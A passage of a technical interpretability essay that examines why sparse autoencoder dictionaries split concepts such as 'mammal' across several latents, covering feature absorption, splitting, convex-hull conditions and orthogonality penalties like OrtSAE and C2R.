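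The total activation falls by about ε(1 − cos θ) times the dog latent's activation, which is a saving unless the two directions are identical. The change is possible only because the mammal latent is active whenever the dog latent is. If the dog latent were sometimes active alone, step 1 would require the mammal latent's activation to be negative in those cases.

The full condition considers all the latents together. For latent d, it is

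−cos θ_d ∈ conv{ z̄ᵢ / |min z̄| : latent d is silent on input i }

The vector cos θ_d contains the cosines between the decoder direction of latent d and those of all the latents. The vector z̄ᵢ contains each latent's activation on input i minus its average activation, and |min z̄| contains the absolute value of the lowest such difference for each latent. The notation conv means the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the listed vectors.

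Mutually exclusive categories pass easily. Suppose a cat latent is active on 5% of inputs, always at the same strength, and never together with the dog latent. When the dog latent is inactive, the cat latent can reach 20 times its average activation, while 1 − cos θ is never more than 2. Dorrell proves that a set of exclusive categories passes at every angle if at least half of the inputs contain none of them.

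Splitting and absorption both turn nested latents into mutually exclusive ones. Splitting removes the parent latent, while absorption narrows it to what the other latents don't cover, here "mammals other than dogs, cats and whales". This fits Zhang, Lin and colleagues' finding that only 0.8% of nested pairs of spelling concepts had nested latents.

Splitting also has no natural end. If an input activates two latents, replacing them with one latent that points exactly along the input would lower the total activation. Inputs from dog texts point in slightly different directions depending on how strong *dog* is relative to *mammal*, so each proportion could have its own latent. Dorrell shows that, with unlimited width, an optimal dictionary has a latent for every direction in which the data extend from the offset b, apart from data very close to b. The objective does not reward stopping at the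 level of "mammal", "dog" or "labrador".

### Nesting without overlap

These results are evidence against overlapping feature directions as the root cause. Absorption appeared in the toy model even though its four features were perpendicular in 50 dimensions, and it disappeared when the same features occurred independently. Dorrell's condition rules out nested latents at 90° just as it does at 45°.

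Overlap between the parent and child directions even reduces the advantage of combining them. The table shows the total activation on an input that contains both with strength 1:

| Cosine between parent and child | Two latents | One combined latent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.95 | 0.05 |

If overlap were the cause, a higher cosine should make the division more attractive, but the saving falls towards zero.

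The argument still depends on the model having a separate "mammal" feature. If it does not, which is possible under the co-occurrence account, the dictionary has no parent feature to divide.

### The test on GPT-2 Small

Dorrell checked the condition on one of Joseph Bloom's sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents at layer 8. On about 65,000 tokens of the kind of web text used in training, none of the 14 million ordered pairs among 3,700 frequently active latents violated it. Dorrell also searched among larger groups of latents and found no violations.

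The result is informative only if some sets of activations fail the test, so Dorrell applied the same sparse autoencoder to data it was not trained on. He found 22 violating pairs at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4, all strict hierarchies. French and German Wikipedia and computer code also produced violations. For example, one latent responds to French words in English text, so it is active on much of French Wikipedia, where a latent for words such as "as" and "like" was active only when the French latent was. In English web text, such pairs are almost always active separately.

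However, the test is easy to pass, because a single token where the child is active and the parent is not can be enough. Suppose a child latent is active on 1% of tokens, always at about the same strength, and its direction is perpendicular to the parent's. One further activation, at 1% of that strength, while the parent is inactive would satisfy the condition. Two latents could therefore be nested almost always and still pass.

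The test also left out the latents for mammals and dogs. It covered only latents active on more than 0.5% of tokens, or more than 0.2% in a second run. According to Neuronpedia, the mammal and dog latents are each active on less than 0.03% of tokens.

Dorrell says the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy them without being optimal. The conditions also describe an ideal case in which each input gets the best possible activations. A standard encoder computes its activations in one step and finds the best ones only in special cases, such as when all the decoder directions are perpendicular, which is impossible with 24,576 latents in 768 dimensions.

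## Fourth explanation: the model does not hold the concept as one unit

The network might group animals by where they live, how they move or which words tend to follow their names, without using the zoological class "mammal". In that case, several partial matches for "mammal" would be a correct finding about the model. The first three explanations assume instead that the network represents "mammal" as one thing, which the dictionary or the labels fail to capture.

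*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that a network's activity could break down neatly into separate directions even if many of them matched no concept people find natural. A comment on the essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's activation rises both when the system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it is polysemantic.

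### Detection, separation and approximation

Zhang and colleagues give this explanation its most precise form. They treat a latent, like a concept, as a set of inputs, namely those on which it is active. They also consider groups of latents, and count a group as active only when all its members are. A group can learn a concept in three increasingly strict senses:

- **Detection:** the group is active on every input in the concept. A latent for animals detects "mammal", and so does a latent that is active on everything.
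- **Separation:** the group is also inactive on every input in the data that lies outside the concept.
- **Approximation:** the group's active region fits the concept throughout activation space, up to a stated error, including places that no data reach.

A latent that separates mammals from all other animals in the data may also be active in large regions of activation space that no text has reached. Its success on the data is therefore weak evidence that it will classify an unfamiliar animal correctly.

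### The convex-hull conditions

A latent's score before ReLU is a linear function of the activation vector plus a constant, so the score midway between two activation vectors is the average of their scores. If a latent is active on both vectors, it must also be active everywhere on the line segment between them.

Zhang and colleagues use this fact to prove when ReLU latents can separate a concept. For a finite set of texts, let C be the vectors for texts in the concept and D the vectors for all other texts:

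- One latent can separate C if and only if the convex hulls of C and D do not meet.
- A group of latents can separate C if and only if the convex hull of C contains no point of D.

For example, suppose a network represents animals by two features, life on land and life in water, and has no feature for mammals.

| Text about | Land | Water |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | 1 | 0 |
| whales | 0 | 1 |
| frogs | ½ | ½ |

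No single latent can separate frog texts from the rest, because frogs lie midway between dogs and whales. Two latents can, if one is active when land exceeds ¼ and the other when water exceeds ¼, since only frog texts activate both. For "mammal", any latent that is active on both dogs and whales is also active on frogs, so even a group of such latents cannot exclude frogs. A ReLU dictionary can only cover "mammal" with separate latents for dogs and whales. A search would return these as two partial matches, which would correctly describe this layer of the network.

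A TopK dictionary can get around this limit because whether a latent is active also depends on the other latents' scores. Suppose k is 2 and there are three latents, one that scores the land value, one that scores the water value and one that always scores 0.4. On dog and whale texts, the third latent has the second-highest score, so it is active. On frog texts, the other two both score 0.5, so the third is inactive. Competition from the other two therefore makes the third latent active on exactly the mammal texts, even though its own score never changes. Zhang and colleagues use a similar example to show that the active region of a TopK latent can have gaps.

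One latent can detect a concept perfectly under the same condition as a linear probe. If a probe detects "mammal" accurately on new texts, one latent could too, and the absence of such a latent from the dictionary needs another explanation. The probe has to work on new texts because, in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a flat boundary can divide almost any 2,305 points into any two groups.

These theorems show what latents could represent if we chose their weights freely, not what they learn to represent in training. Groups of latents can also represent far more concepts than single latents can. A dictionary of 24,576 latents can represent at most 24,576 concepts if each concept has its own latent, but about 302 million if each has its own pair. The practical limit is much lower because many pairs of latents are never active together.

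### The concept lattice

Zhang and colleagues compare whole systems of concepts using formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that orders sets by what their members share. They start with a set of inputs, list the latents that are active on all of them, and find every input on which all these latents are active. The result is the smallest region that contains the original set and that the dictionary can pick out by which latents are active together. These regions form a concept lattice when ordered by inclusion.

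In the separate dictionary for the four-direction example, all dog texts, and only dog texts, activate both the mammal and dog latents. The mammal latent is the only one active on every mammal text, so the region for "dog" lies below the region for "mammal". In the combined dictionary, the mammal latent is active only on general text. No latent is active on every mammal text, so the smallest region containing all mammal texts is the whole dataset.

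A region in a lattice can have more than one parent, so the region for whales could lie below both "mammal" and "marine animal". The lattice also contains regions with no everyday name, which could be candidates for the new words that Hewitt and colleagues propose.

However, a lattice can show a hierarchy where the concepts have none. Zhang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on overlapping clusters of points in a plane, with no parent–child relations in the labels. The regions for inner clusters covered 92% to 95% of their outer neighbours, compared with 70% to 73% in the other direction. So some clusters looked like parents of others only because of their positions.

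### Images and reviews

Zhang and colleagues tested groups of latents on two real datasets. One was Imagenette, which contains photographs in ten classes, and they represented these with vectors from the image model DINOv3. The other was a set of sentences from Yelp reviews, labelled with one to five stars, which they represented with vectors from an OpenAI text model. For each concept, they ranked the latents by F1 and measured how well they could identify the concept by checking whether the top N latents were all active, for N up to 20.

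With ReLU dictionaries, 13 of the 15 concepts got their best score from several latents. In one dictionary, F1 for "tench", a kind of fish, rose from 0.446 with one latent to 0.768 with five. For one-star sentences, three latents raised F1 only from 0.541 to 0.590. But across both types of dictionary, the best score for 12 of the 15 concepts came from a single TopK latent. The number of latents a concept needs therefore depends partly on the encoder.

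The researchers also trained dictionaries without any tench photographs. With the photographs, the best single TopK latent for tench reached an F1 of 0.98. Without them, the best combination of latents reached 0.80. In the ReLU version, removing the photographs lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.74, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61. The image model was the same in every case, so this scattering came from the dictionary's training data, which supports the second explanation rather than the fourth.

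A linear classifier also separated the Imagenette classes almost perfectly, with an F1 of about 0.998 on its own training data. The best combinations of latents reached 0.897 with TopK and 0.752 with ReLU. The classifier had the advantage of learning from labels, but the comparison suggests that the image vectors contained simple boundaries that the dictionaries missed.

The Yelp labels are a better example of a human category that we have little reason to expect in a model. Each sentence gets its review's rating, so a neutral sentence such as "We sat by the window" could count as a four-star sentence. Features may match "four-star sentence" poorly because the category groups sentences that have little in common.

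### Letters and weekdays in Gemma 2

The strongest evidence for different categories comes from the 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B mentioned earlier. Zhang and colleagues used the first-letter task on 168,964 tokens and again matched each letter to the narrowest latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. They counted a match as good if at least 70% of the tokens the latent fired on began with the letter. Only 5% of the 936 letter-dictionary pairs passed. The figure was also 5% when they chose the latent with the highest F1 instead.

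In 55% of the combinations, the latent covered nearly all of the letter's tokens but was active on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second position. Depending on the letter, the latents were active on 25% to 90% of tokens with the letter in second position, but on only 3% to 27% of tokens with the letter in neither of the first two positions. The dictionaries had apparently learned a category close to "has this letter near the start".

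This category also helps explain why only 0.8% of nested concept pairs had nested latents. For example, "begins with tw" is a child of "begins with t", but tokens that begin with "tw" also have a "w" near the start. In one dictionary, the latent for "w" was narrower than the one for "t", so "begins with tw" matched the "w" latent, which hardly overlapped with the "t" latent. For 27% of two-letter prefixes, neither the prefix's latent nor the first letter's latent contained the other. When the researchers replaced the prefix with an equally large random set of tokens beginning with that letter, this happened in only 1.4% of cases.

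Some of the pairs matched a word list with a broader group by meaning, such as weekdays with "time". Weekdays had their own latents, but these mostly lay outside the latent for "time". Across all such pairs, neither latent contained the other in 60% of cases, compared with 13% for random subsets. However, the latents were correctly nested in 12% of cases, a much higher share than for any kind of spelling concept. There were only 11 such pairs, each tested in all 36 dictionaries, and none concerned kinds of animal.

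These results may not carry over to "mammal". Grouping dogs with cats is more useful for predicting text than grouping words by their first letter. The test also used tokens without normal surrounding text, so it could detect only properties of single words.

A more serious objection is that a linear probe identified the first letter of new tokens from the same activations with an accuracy of 0.958. By the convex-hull condition, a single latent could therefore have come close to separating each letter, so the activations did not force the dictionaries to learn "near the start" instead. A defender of the explanation can reply that the model may not use the letter as a unit even though a probe can read it, but that reply needs evidence from outside the dictionary.

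The structure also changed with sparsity, even though the model did not. In the TopK dictionaries with about 65,000 latents, the researchers measured how often a letter's broad latent was active when a narrower latent was:

| L0 | Broad latent active when a narrower one is |
|---|---|
| 40 | 41% |
| 160 | 91% |
| 640 | 99% |

At an L0 of 640, however, the broad latent covered at least half the tokens of nine letters on average. If each dictionary directly showed the model's categories, one layer would have three different hierarchies.

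### Absorption between overlapping categories

In the third explanation, the narrower latent in absorption is a child of the broad one. Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing latents in these dictionaries, and in 99.99% of cases neither the absorbing latent nor the broad one contained the other.

This figure is less informative than it looks because absorption keeps the broad latent inactive where the narrower one is active, which by itself stops their active regions from being nested. In the combined dictionary, for example, the mammal and dog latents are never active together, although every dog is a mammal. A more useful result is that about half of the tokens that activated an absorbing latent did not begin with the letter.

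In one dictionary, the broad latent for "s" missed 682 test tokens that began with "s", and a single latent for "st" absorbed 306 of them. But the "st" latent was also active on tokens such as "estanding" and "isStatic", and only 56% of the tokens it was active on began with "s". Other absorbing latents covered a word together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause". These categories are coherent, but only some of their members begin with the letter in question. Similarly, a latent for pets could replace the mammal latent on stories about dogs and also be active on stories about goldfish.

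Sparsity still matters in this explanation. In TopK dictionaries with k = 20, the broad latent had a positive score on 85% to 96% of the tokens where only a narrower latent was active, but it stayed inactive because at least 20 other latents scored higher. The overlap between categories helps explain which latents replaced it. With k at 80 or more, the broad latent typically ranked between 500th and 2,900th, so a slightly larger k would not have activated it.

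### Hierarchies that start from the latents

A list of human concepts can miss whatever hierarchy a dictionary has, so Zhang and colleagues also started from the latents. They paired each latent with the smallest latent that contained at least 70% of its tokens. They then had a language model describe both and used the descriptions to sort new tokens. A pair passed if the broader description fitted the narrower latent's tokens and the narrower description did not fit the broader latent's remaining tokens.

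| Share of tokens that activate the broader latent | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 40 | 70% |
| 1–10% | 37 | 32% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 3% |

For example, latents for Reuters and CNN lay under one for news media. No pair passed when the researchers replaced the broader latent with another of the same size. Sparse autoencoders can therefore have a latent for a broad category with narrower latents below it, which is what a search for "mammal" would ideally find. This arrangement is not typical, though, because 87% of the latents with a broader latent above them belonged to the last group.

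The method also makes success easier in this direction, because a language model can write a description for almost any set of tokens, whereas a human concept has to match an existing latent.

Some concepts appeared only when two latents were active together. The researchers studied 120 pairs that were active together at least five times as often as chance would predict. For 37 of them, a short description matched the tokens that activated both latents, with an F1 above 0.7. In one pair, one latent responded to names of ancient peoples and places and the other to words for outdated things, and both were active on "ancient", "fossil" and "antiquity". But six pairs had no recognisable common meaning, even though they were often active together.

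### Concepts that form a curve or surface

A concept may need several latents because its examples vary continuously instead of lying along one direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts whose vectors form a manifold, such as a smooth curve or surface. It shows that sparse autoencoders can capture a manifold globally, with a small group of latents whose directions together span it, or locally, with many latents that each cover one part.

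Suppose a network represents the time of year as a position on a circle of radius 1, with December next to January. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every position exactly, but most positions need two of them. If only one latent can be active, the dictionary has to cover the circle with evenly spaced latents:

| Latents around the circle | Largest squared error |
|---|---|
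| 4 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.07 |
| 36 | 0.01 |

A wide, sparse dictionary can therefore use about 36 latents for something that varies in only two dimensions. Each might get a label such as "early spring", and a search for "time of year" would find all of them. No single latent represents the whole circle, so it would be correct for the search to return several.

If mammals shade into one another in a similar way, from pets to farm animals to wild animals, latents for particular kinds could cover this range too. The model could still have a separate "mammal" direction. If every point on the circle also contained *mammal* at strength 1, the latents around the circle would all contain *mammal*, and the average cosine between their directions would be 0.5 instead of 0.

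According to Dorrell's result, the best dictionary of unlimited width has a latent for nearly every direction in the data, whether or not all the data share one direction. Many neighbouring latents are therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a broader unit.

### Different directions for images and text

Models that process both images and text may represent one concept in two directions. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained separate sparse autoencoders on image vectors and caption vectors from models such as CLIP. For each of 65 kinds of object, they found one latent that identified it in photographs and another that identified it in captions. The average cosine distance between the two decoder directions was 0.511 (a cosine similarity of 0.489).

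One shared latent would reconstruct such a pair badly. If the cosine between the two directions is ρ, the best shared direction lies halfway between them and misses (1 − ρ)/2 of each vector's squared length, or about 26% at ρ = 0.489. Lee and colleagues prove that if features are rarely active and the dictionary has enough latents, giving each direction its own latent brings the reconstruction error close to its minimum. A dictionary trained on both images and captions could therefore correctly have two "dog" latents.

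Lee and colleagues also considered methods that reward the two latents for being active together. In a simplified case with one concept, the directions merge once the weight of this reward exceeds 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), or about 0.69 at ρ = 0.489. The dictionary then has one latent for the concept but loses the 26%. As an alternative, they kept the two dictionaries separate and paired latents that tended to be active on matching images and captions. When they used these pairs to search for an image's caption, the first result was correct 16.0% of the time, compared with 6.1% for one shared sparse autoencoder.

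Some of the difference in direction could come from the dictionaries, because separate training runs never learn exactly the same directions. But this does not explain all of it, because the image and caption directions were further apart than those from two runs on images or two runs on captions. The latents may also include things that accompany the object in only one medium. For example, a latent for dogs in photographs might contain some "grass", which captions often leave out. Costa and colleagues' results for CLIP suggest that the choice of encoder also matters. Differences between images and text cannot explain the case of "mammal" in GPT-2 Small, which processes only text.

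### Coherent patterns without everyday names

The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 may detect a single shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread this neuron and others like it. The essay attributes most apparently unrelated responses to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one core pattern and adds related variants. If neurons divide the world by such patterns, the concept "cat" will match several neurons, and each of them will also respond to things other than cats.

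Cammarata supports this by comparing image models. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. A shortage of neurons therefore cannot be the whole reason the original neurons were hard to interpret.

Research on language models also gives some support. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel.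 The inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact. Knowledge about mammals could likewise involve many units that each have a clear meaning, without any unit for "mammal".

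Whether the "John" neuron has one meaning depends on the criterion. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several, including a coherent set of inputs, a short description and a single causal role, and that a unit can meet one and fail another. The "John" neuron fits the causal role criterion better than the coherent inputs criterion.

There is also evidence against Cammarata's view. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) reports that sparse autoencoders could split some polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1's early layers into parts with clearer meanings. The autoencoders also revealed curve detectors that were missing among the neurons. This suggests that some neurons do mix several things, although sparse training can also divide a single coherent pattern.

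Larger models are not clearly simpler either. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. This makes a complete explanation of a prediction longer, but it does not show that any single neuron has several meanings.

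Almost any two things have something in common, so it is easy to claim after the fact that a unit responds to a shared pattern. The claim becomes testable if it predicts new cases. If the cat-and-car neuron detects a shape, it should respond to other objects with that shape and stop responding when an edit removes the shape from a picture of a cat. Similarly, if a unit that seems to represent mammals really represents furry, four-legged bodies, it should be active on a description of a teddy bear and inactive on a description of a whale.

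## What happens when overlap between directions is penalised

The four explanations predict different results for three tests: pushing the decoder directions apart during training, enlarging or structuring the dictionary, and looking for a single direction in the model itself.

| Explanation | Directions pushed apart | Larger or structured dictionary | A "mammal" direction in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
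| Feature directions overlap | Fewer stray matches, but worse reconstruction | Little change | Present, but not perpendicular to "dog" |
| Dictionary or labels incomplete | Little change, unless freed latents cover missing concepts | A missing latent may appear, a missing label does not | Present |
| Sparse training divides the concept | Mammal latent active on more dog text | Width alone makes it worse, protecting broad latents helps | Present, including on dog text |
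| Model has no such unit | Still no complete match | Finer latents, still no complete match | Absent, or present but unused |

The first and third explanations both predict that pushing directions apart will help, so an improvement does not show which is correct. How much reconstruction worsens and which problems remain are more informative.

### The OrtSAE penalty

The essay *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* suggested penalising overlap between decoder directions in 2024. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, turned the idea into a training method. They argue that absorption gives latents shared content and so raises the cosines between them. So does composition, where a latent merges independent features, such as "red" and "square" into "red square". Their method adds three steps to ordinary training:

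1. Divide the latents at random into chunks of 8,192. A dictionary of 65,536 latents has eight chunks.
2. For each latent, find the largest cosine between its decoder direction and any other in the same chunk.
3. Square these cosines, average them over all latents, multiply the result by 0.25 and add it to the loss.

Splitting the latents into chunks reduces the number of pairs to compare from about 2.1 billion to 270 million. Two similar latents share a chunk in about one step in eight, which is often enough over a long training run. The penalty squares the cosine similarity, so a pair with a cosine of 0.7 is penalised 49 times as much as a pair with a cosine of 0.1.

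Korznikov and colleagues compared this method with BatchTopK, which it builds on, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70, the absorption rate was 0.17 (65%) lower than with BatchTopK, and the composition score was 0.06 (15%) lower. To measure composition, they trained a second, smaller sparse autoencoder to rebuild the decoder directions from shared parts and recorded how much of their variance it explained. The lower composition score is partly a result of the method's design, since perpendicular directions have no parts in common.

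The paper also reports that 9% of latents in the OrtSAE dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with every latent in the BatchTopK dictionary, while 1.5% of BatchTopK latents were that dissimilar to every OrtSAE latent. The distinct OrtSAE latents may represent concepts that BatchTopK missed, which would fit the second explanation, but low similarity alone does not show that they represent anything in the model.

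One example closely resembles the case of "mammal" and "dog". A BatchTopK latent was active only on the word "Queen". Its direction was nearly a weighted sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and another for titles and royal concepts, so it had apparently included the broader concept.

Penalising overlap made reconstruction slightly worse. At layer 20, the share of variance explained fell from 0.843 to 0.836, while the average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.354 to 0.112. At layer 12, replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions raised its prediction loss from 2.4533 to 2.5312 with BatchTopK and to 2.5319 with OrtSAE.

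So most of the overlap in the ordinary dictionary was unnecessary, both for reconstruction and for fitting all the directions into the space. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, derived a limit on overlap that still leaves room for all of a dictionary's directions, and found that pretrained dictionaries often exceed it. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, their formula gives a maximum cosine of about 0.31.

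This is evidence against crowding but not against shared content, because perpendicular directions can reconstruct vectors that overlap, as they do for dog and cat text in the running example.

### A helpful penalty without overlapping features

The penalty's success does not prove that overlap is the cause, as the running example shows. In the combined dictionary, each latent's largest cosine similarity with another latent is 0.71, so the mean penalty is 0.71² ≈ 0.5. In the separate dictionary, all directions are perpendicular, so the penalty is 0.

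With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.2 and four equally common kinds of text, the average losses are:

| | Separate | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error and L1 penalty | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Overlap penalty, with a weight of 0.25 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Total | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The combined dictionary has the lower loss until the overlap penalty is added. The separate dictionary then has the lower loss, and the mammal latent becomes active on dog text. The four features were already perpendicular, so the overlap between latents came from absorption. The penalty helps because it makes absorption increase the loss.

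The outcome also depends on how many latents can be active. Under a BatchTopK rule that allows an average of one active latent per text, the separate dictionary has an average error of 0.75. The overlap penalty would need a weight above 1.5 to offset this error. If the rule allows 1.75 latents per text, both dictionaries reconstruct exactly, and even a tiny weight favours the separate one.

A family of dictionaries with partial absorption lies between these two. Each child latent has the direction of its specific part plus δ times *mammal*. When these latents are scaled to length one, the mean overlap penalty is δ²/(1 + δ²). Absorption reduces the total activation on dog text by 1 + δ − √(1 + δ²). When δ is small, this reduction is close to δ and the penalty is close to δ², so a little absorption always lowers the loss. With the weights used above and exact reconstruction, the loss is lowest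 when δ is about 0.26.

At this point the mammal latent activates at 0.74 on dog text instead of 1, but the absorption score would not count this as absorption. Some of the measured improvement in real dictionaries could likewise be a change from full to partial absorption.

As Dorrell's condition implies, perpendicular directions do not remove the pressure for sparsity, so the overlap penalty has to outweigh it.

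### Overlap and absorption can change separately

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, object that OrtSAE works on decoder directions, whereas absorption concerns when latents are active. Their penalty combines the two. For each latent i, it takes the nearest neighbour j by decoder direction and computes

cos²(dᵢ, dⱼ) × (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

The vector zᵢ contains the activations of latent i on every input in a training batch, and ‖zᵢ‖ is its length. Negative cosines count as zero.

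Penalising the sum of the latents' activation-vector lengths discourages splitting a concept across latents. Suppose a concept is present with strength 1 on 20 inputs. If one latent fires on all 20, its activation vector has length √20, or about 4.5. If two latents fire on ten inputs each, their lengths add up to 2√10, or about 6.3. An L1 penalty is the same in both cases, because the total activation is 20.

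For a parent and child, the result depends on how often the parent occurs alone compared with how often it occurs with the child. If *mammal* occurs alone on m inputs and together with *dog* on n, separate latents have a combined length of √(m + n) + √n, compared with √m + √(2n) under full absorption. The combined length is smaller for separate latents only if m is larger than n. Jin and colleagues prove a more general condition, which held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

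Each type of dictionary was trained five times on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The comparison included Matryoshka dictionaries, which have a nested structure.

| Type | Average cosine with nearest neighbour | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 |
| C2R | 0.099 | 0.066 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 |

The Matryoshka dictionaries had the least absorption despite having nearly twice as much overlap as OrtSAE or C2R. Their reconstructions preserved the model's predictions slightly less well. The difference in absorption between OrtSAE and C2R is uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

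An ablation shows even more clearly that absorption can fall while overlap increases. When Jin and colleagues applied their penalty to all pairs of latents instead of nearest neighbours, absorption fell to 0.026, while overlap, measured by the average nearest cosine, rose to 0.57. Reconstruction also became much worse, so this is not a useful dictionary, but the result is hard to explain if overlap causes absorption.

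Results from gradually increasing the penalty's weight support the same conclusion. At a weight of 0.5, the average nearest cosine had fallen by 36%, but absorption had fallen by only 13%. Absorption had fallen by 70% once the weight reached 5.

These penalties changed feature splitting much less. In the five-run comparison, the average number of main latents per letter was 1.10 with BatchTopK and 1.04 with C2R, again with overlapping confidence intervals. There was little splitting to remove in this task, so the results are weak evidence of how the penalties would affect a concept with many natural kinds, such as "mammal".

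Some absorption remained even when the average nearest cosine was close to that of random directions. One reason may be that absorption needs little overlap. Chanin and colleagues' "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. An overlap of that size adds 0.014 to a squared penalty, and a high activation can make up for the small cosine.

### Perpendicular directions and cleaner interventions

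Less overlap could be useful even if overlap does not cause scattered matches. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf studied whether less overlap lets researchers change one concept without disturbing others (*Superposition Without Interference?*, 2026). In their theoretical model, a latent's reading is the dot product of the activation vector and the latent's decoder direction. Raising one latent by 1 therefore changes the reading of every other latent by the cosine between their decoder directions.

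In the combined dictionary, raising the dog latent by 1 raises the readings for mammal, cat and whale by 0.71, 0.5 and 0.5. The squares of these side effects add up to 1, which equals the square of the intended change. The same change in the separate dictionary has no side effects. Miller and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average error in the model's output after such a change, and part of this bound grows with the average squared cosine.

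The researchers further trained a TopK sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with a penalty on the squared dot products between all pairs of decoder directions. They estimated this penalty from 1,024 random latents at each step. They then froze the decoder, inserted the sparse autoencoder into the model and trained the model to work with it on mathematical problems.

One intervention experiment swapped the latents that represent first names while the model solved problems about people. The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strongest penalty and in 62.2% without one. Accuracy on the problems was about the same. However, the two weaker penalties left the rest of the answer less similar to the original than no penalty did, so the benefit did not grow steadily with the penalty.

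This is good evidence that a model can work with nearly perpendicular directions. It is weaker evidence about the directions an ordinary model uses, because the training changed the model to suit the dictionary.

### Penalising latents that other directions can rebuild

*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) penalises a latent if a second sparse autoencoder can easily rebuild its decoder direction. The two autoencoders train in alternation. For GPT-2 Large, the main dictionary had 20,480 latents and the second had only 1,800, so the second had to rebuild directions from parts that many latents share. A latent's penalty is exp(−e/σ²), where e is the squared error of the rebuilt direction and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as e grows.

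Suppose the second dictionary contained only *mammal*, and σ² were 1. It would rebuild a combined dog direction with an error of 0.5, giving a penalty of 0.61. A pure *dog* direction would have an error of 1 and a penalty of 0.37. The method would therefore favour the pure direction, even though it never directly compares latents in the main dictionary.

The best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' activity by 7.5%. In a test where a language model used a latent's description to tell real examples from altered ones, the average score rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Results for Gemma 2 9B were in the same direction, but training had not fully converged in that case.

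The examples show latents becoming narrower. An ordinary latent for "too" covered both "too hot" and "me too", while the new dictionary had a separate latent for each. But the description scores for the two new latents were 0.68 and 0.17, lower than the original's 0.73. A latent for "let" split into three, and only one of them scored higher than the original, by a small margin. A word can therefore still match more latents when the set is purer, and these cases are hard to tell apart from ordinary feature splitting.

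With the strongest penalty, the correlation between latents rose by 2.6% to 3.8% instead of falling, and reconstruction error increased by 13% to 20%. Levinson attributes this to a strong penalty separating directions even when their similarity reflects real structure in the data.

### Features that are truly similar

A uniform penalty discourages overlap between two directions whether it comes from absorption or from the model representing two things similarly. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap can be useful when features are correlated. In its small networks, the overlap between the representations of the months of the year reflected their shared structure.

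Suppose the dictionary for the earlier time-of-year circle has one latent for each month. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.87, so the mean OrtSAE penalty is 0.75, higher than for the combined mammal dictionary. The version with four latents has a penalty of 0, so training with OrtSAE could produce that version instead, and "December" would then partially match two latents rather than completely match one.

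The penalty is much smaller when the directions are less similar. If *dog* and *cat* have a cosine of 0.3 and are both perpendicular to *mammal* and *whale*, the mean penalty for the four correct directions is 0.045. But even without this penalty, ordinary sparse autoencoders may have trouble with correlated features. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues found that common designs implicitly assume nearly perpendicular directions, which limited their ability to extract correlated features from images of handwritten digits.

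Penalising overlap may suppress rare features more than common ones. OrtSAE applies the same penalty for a given cosine similarity whether a latent is active on one token in a hundred or one in a million, but the rarer latent contributes far less to reconstruction. Jin and colleagues found that 4.61% of OrtSAE latents were never active, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK and 0.90% for C2R. The C2R penalty grows with activation, which should protect rare latents, but Jin and colleagues warn that it too may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

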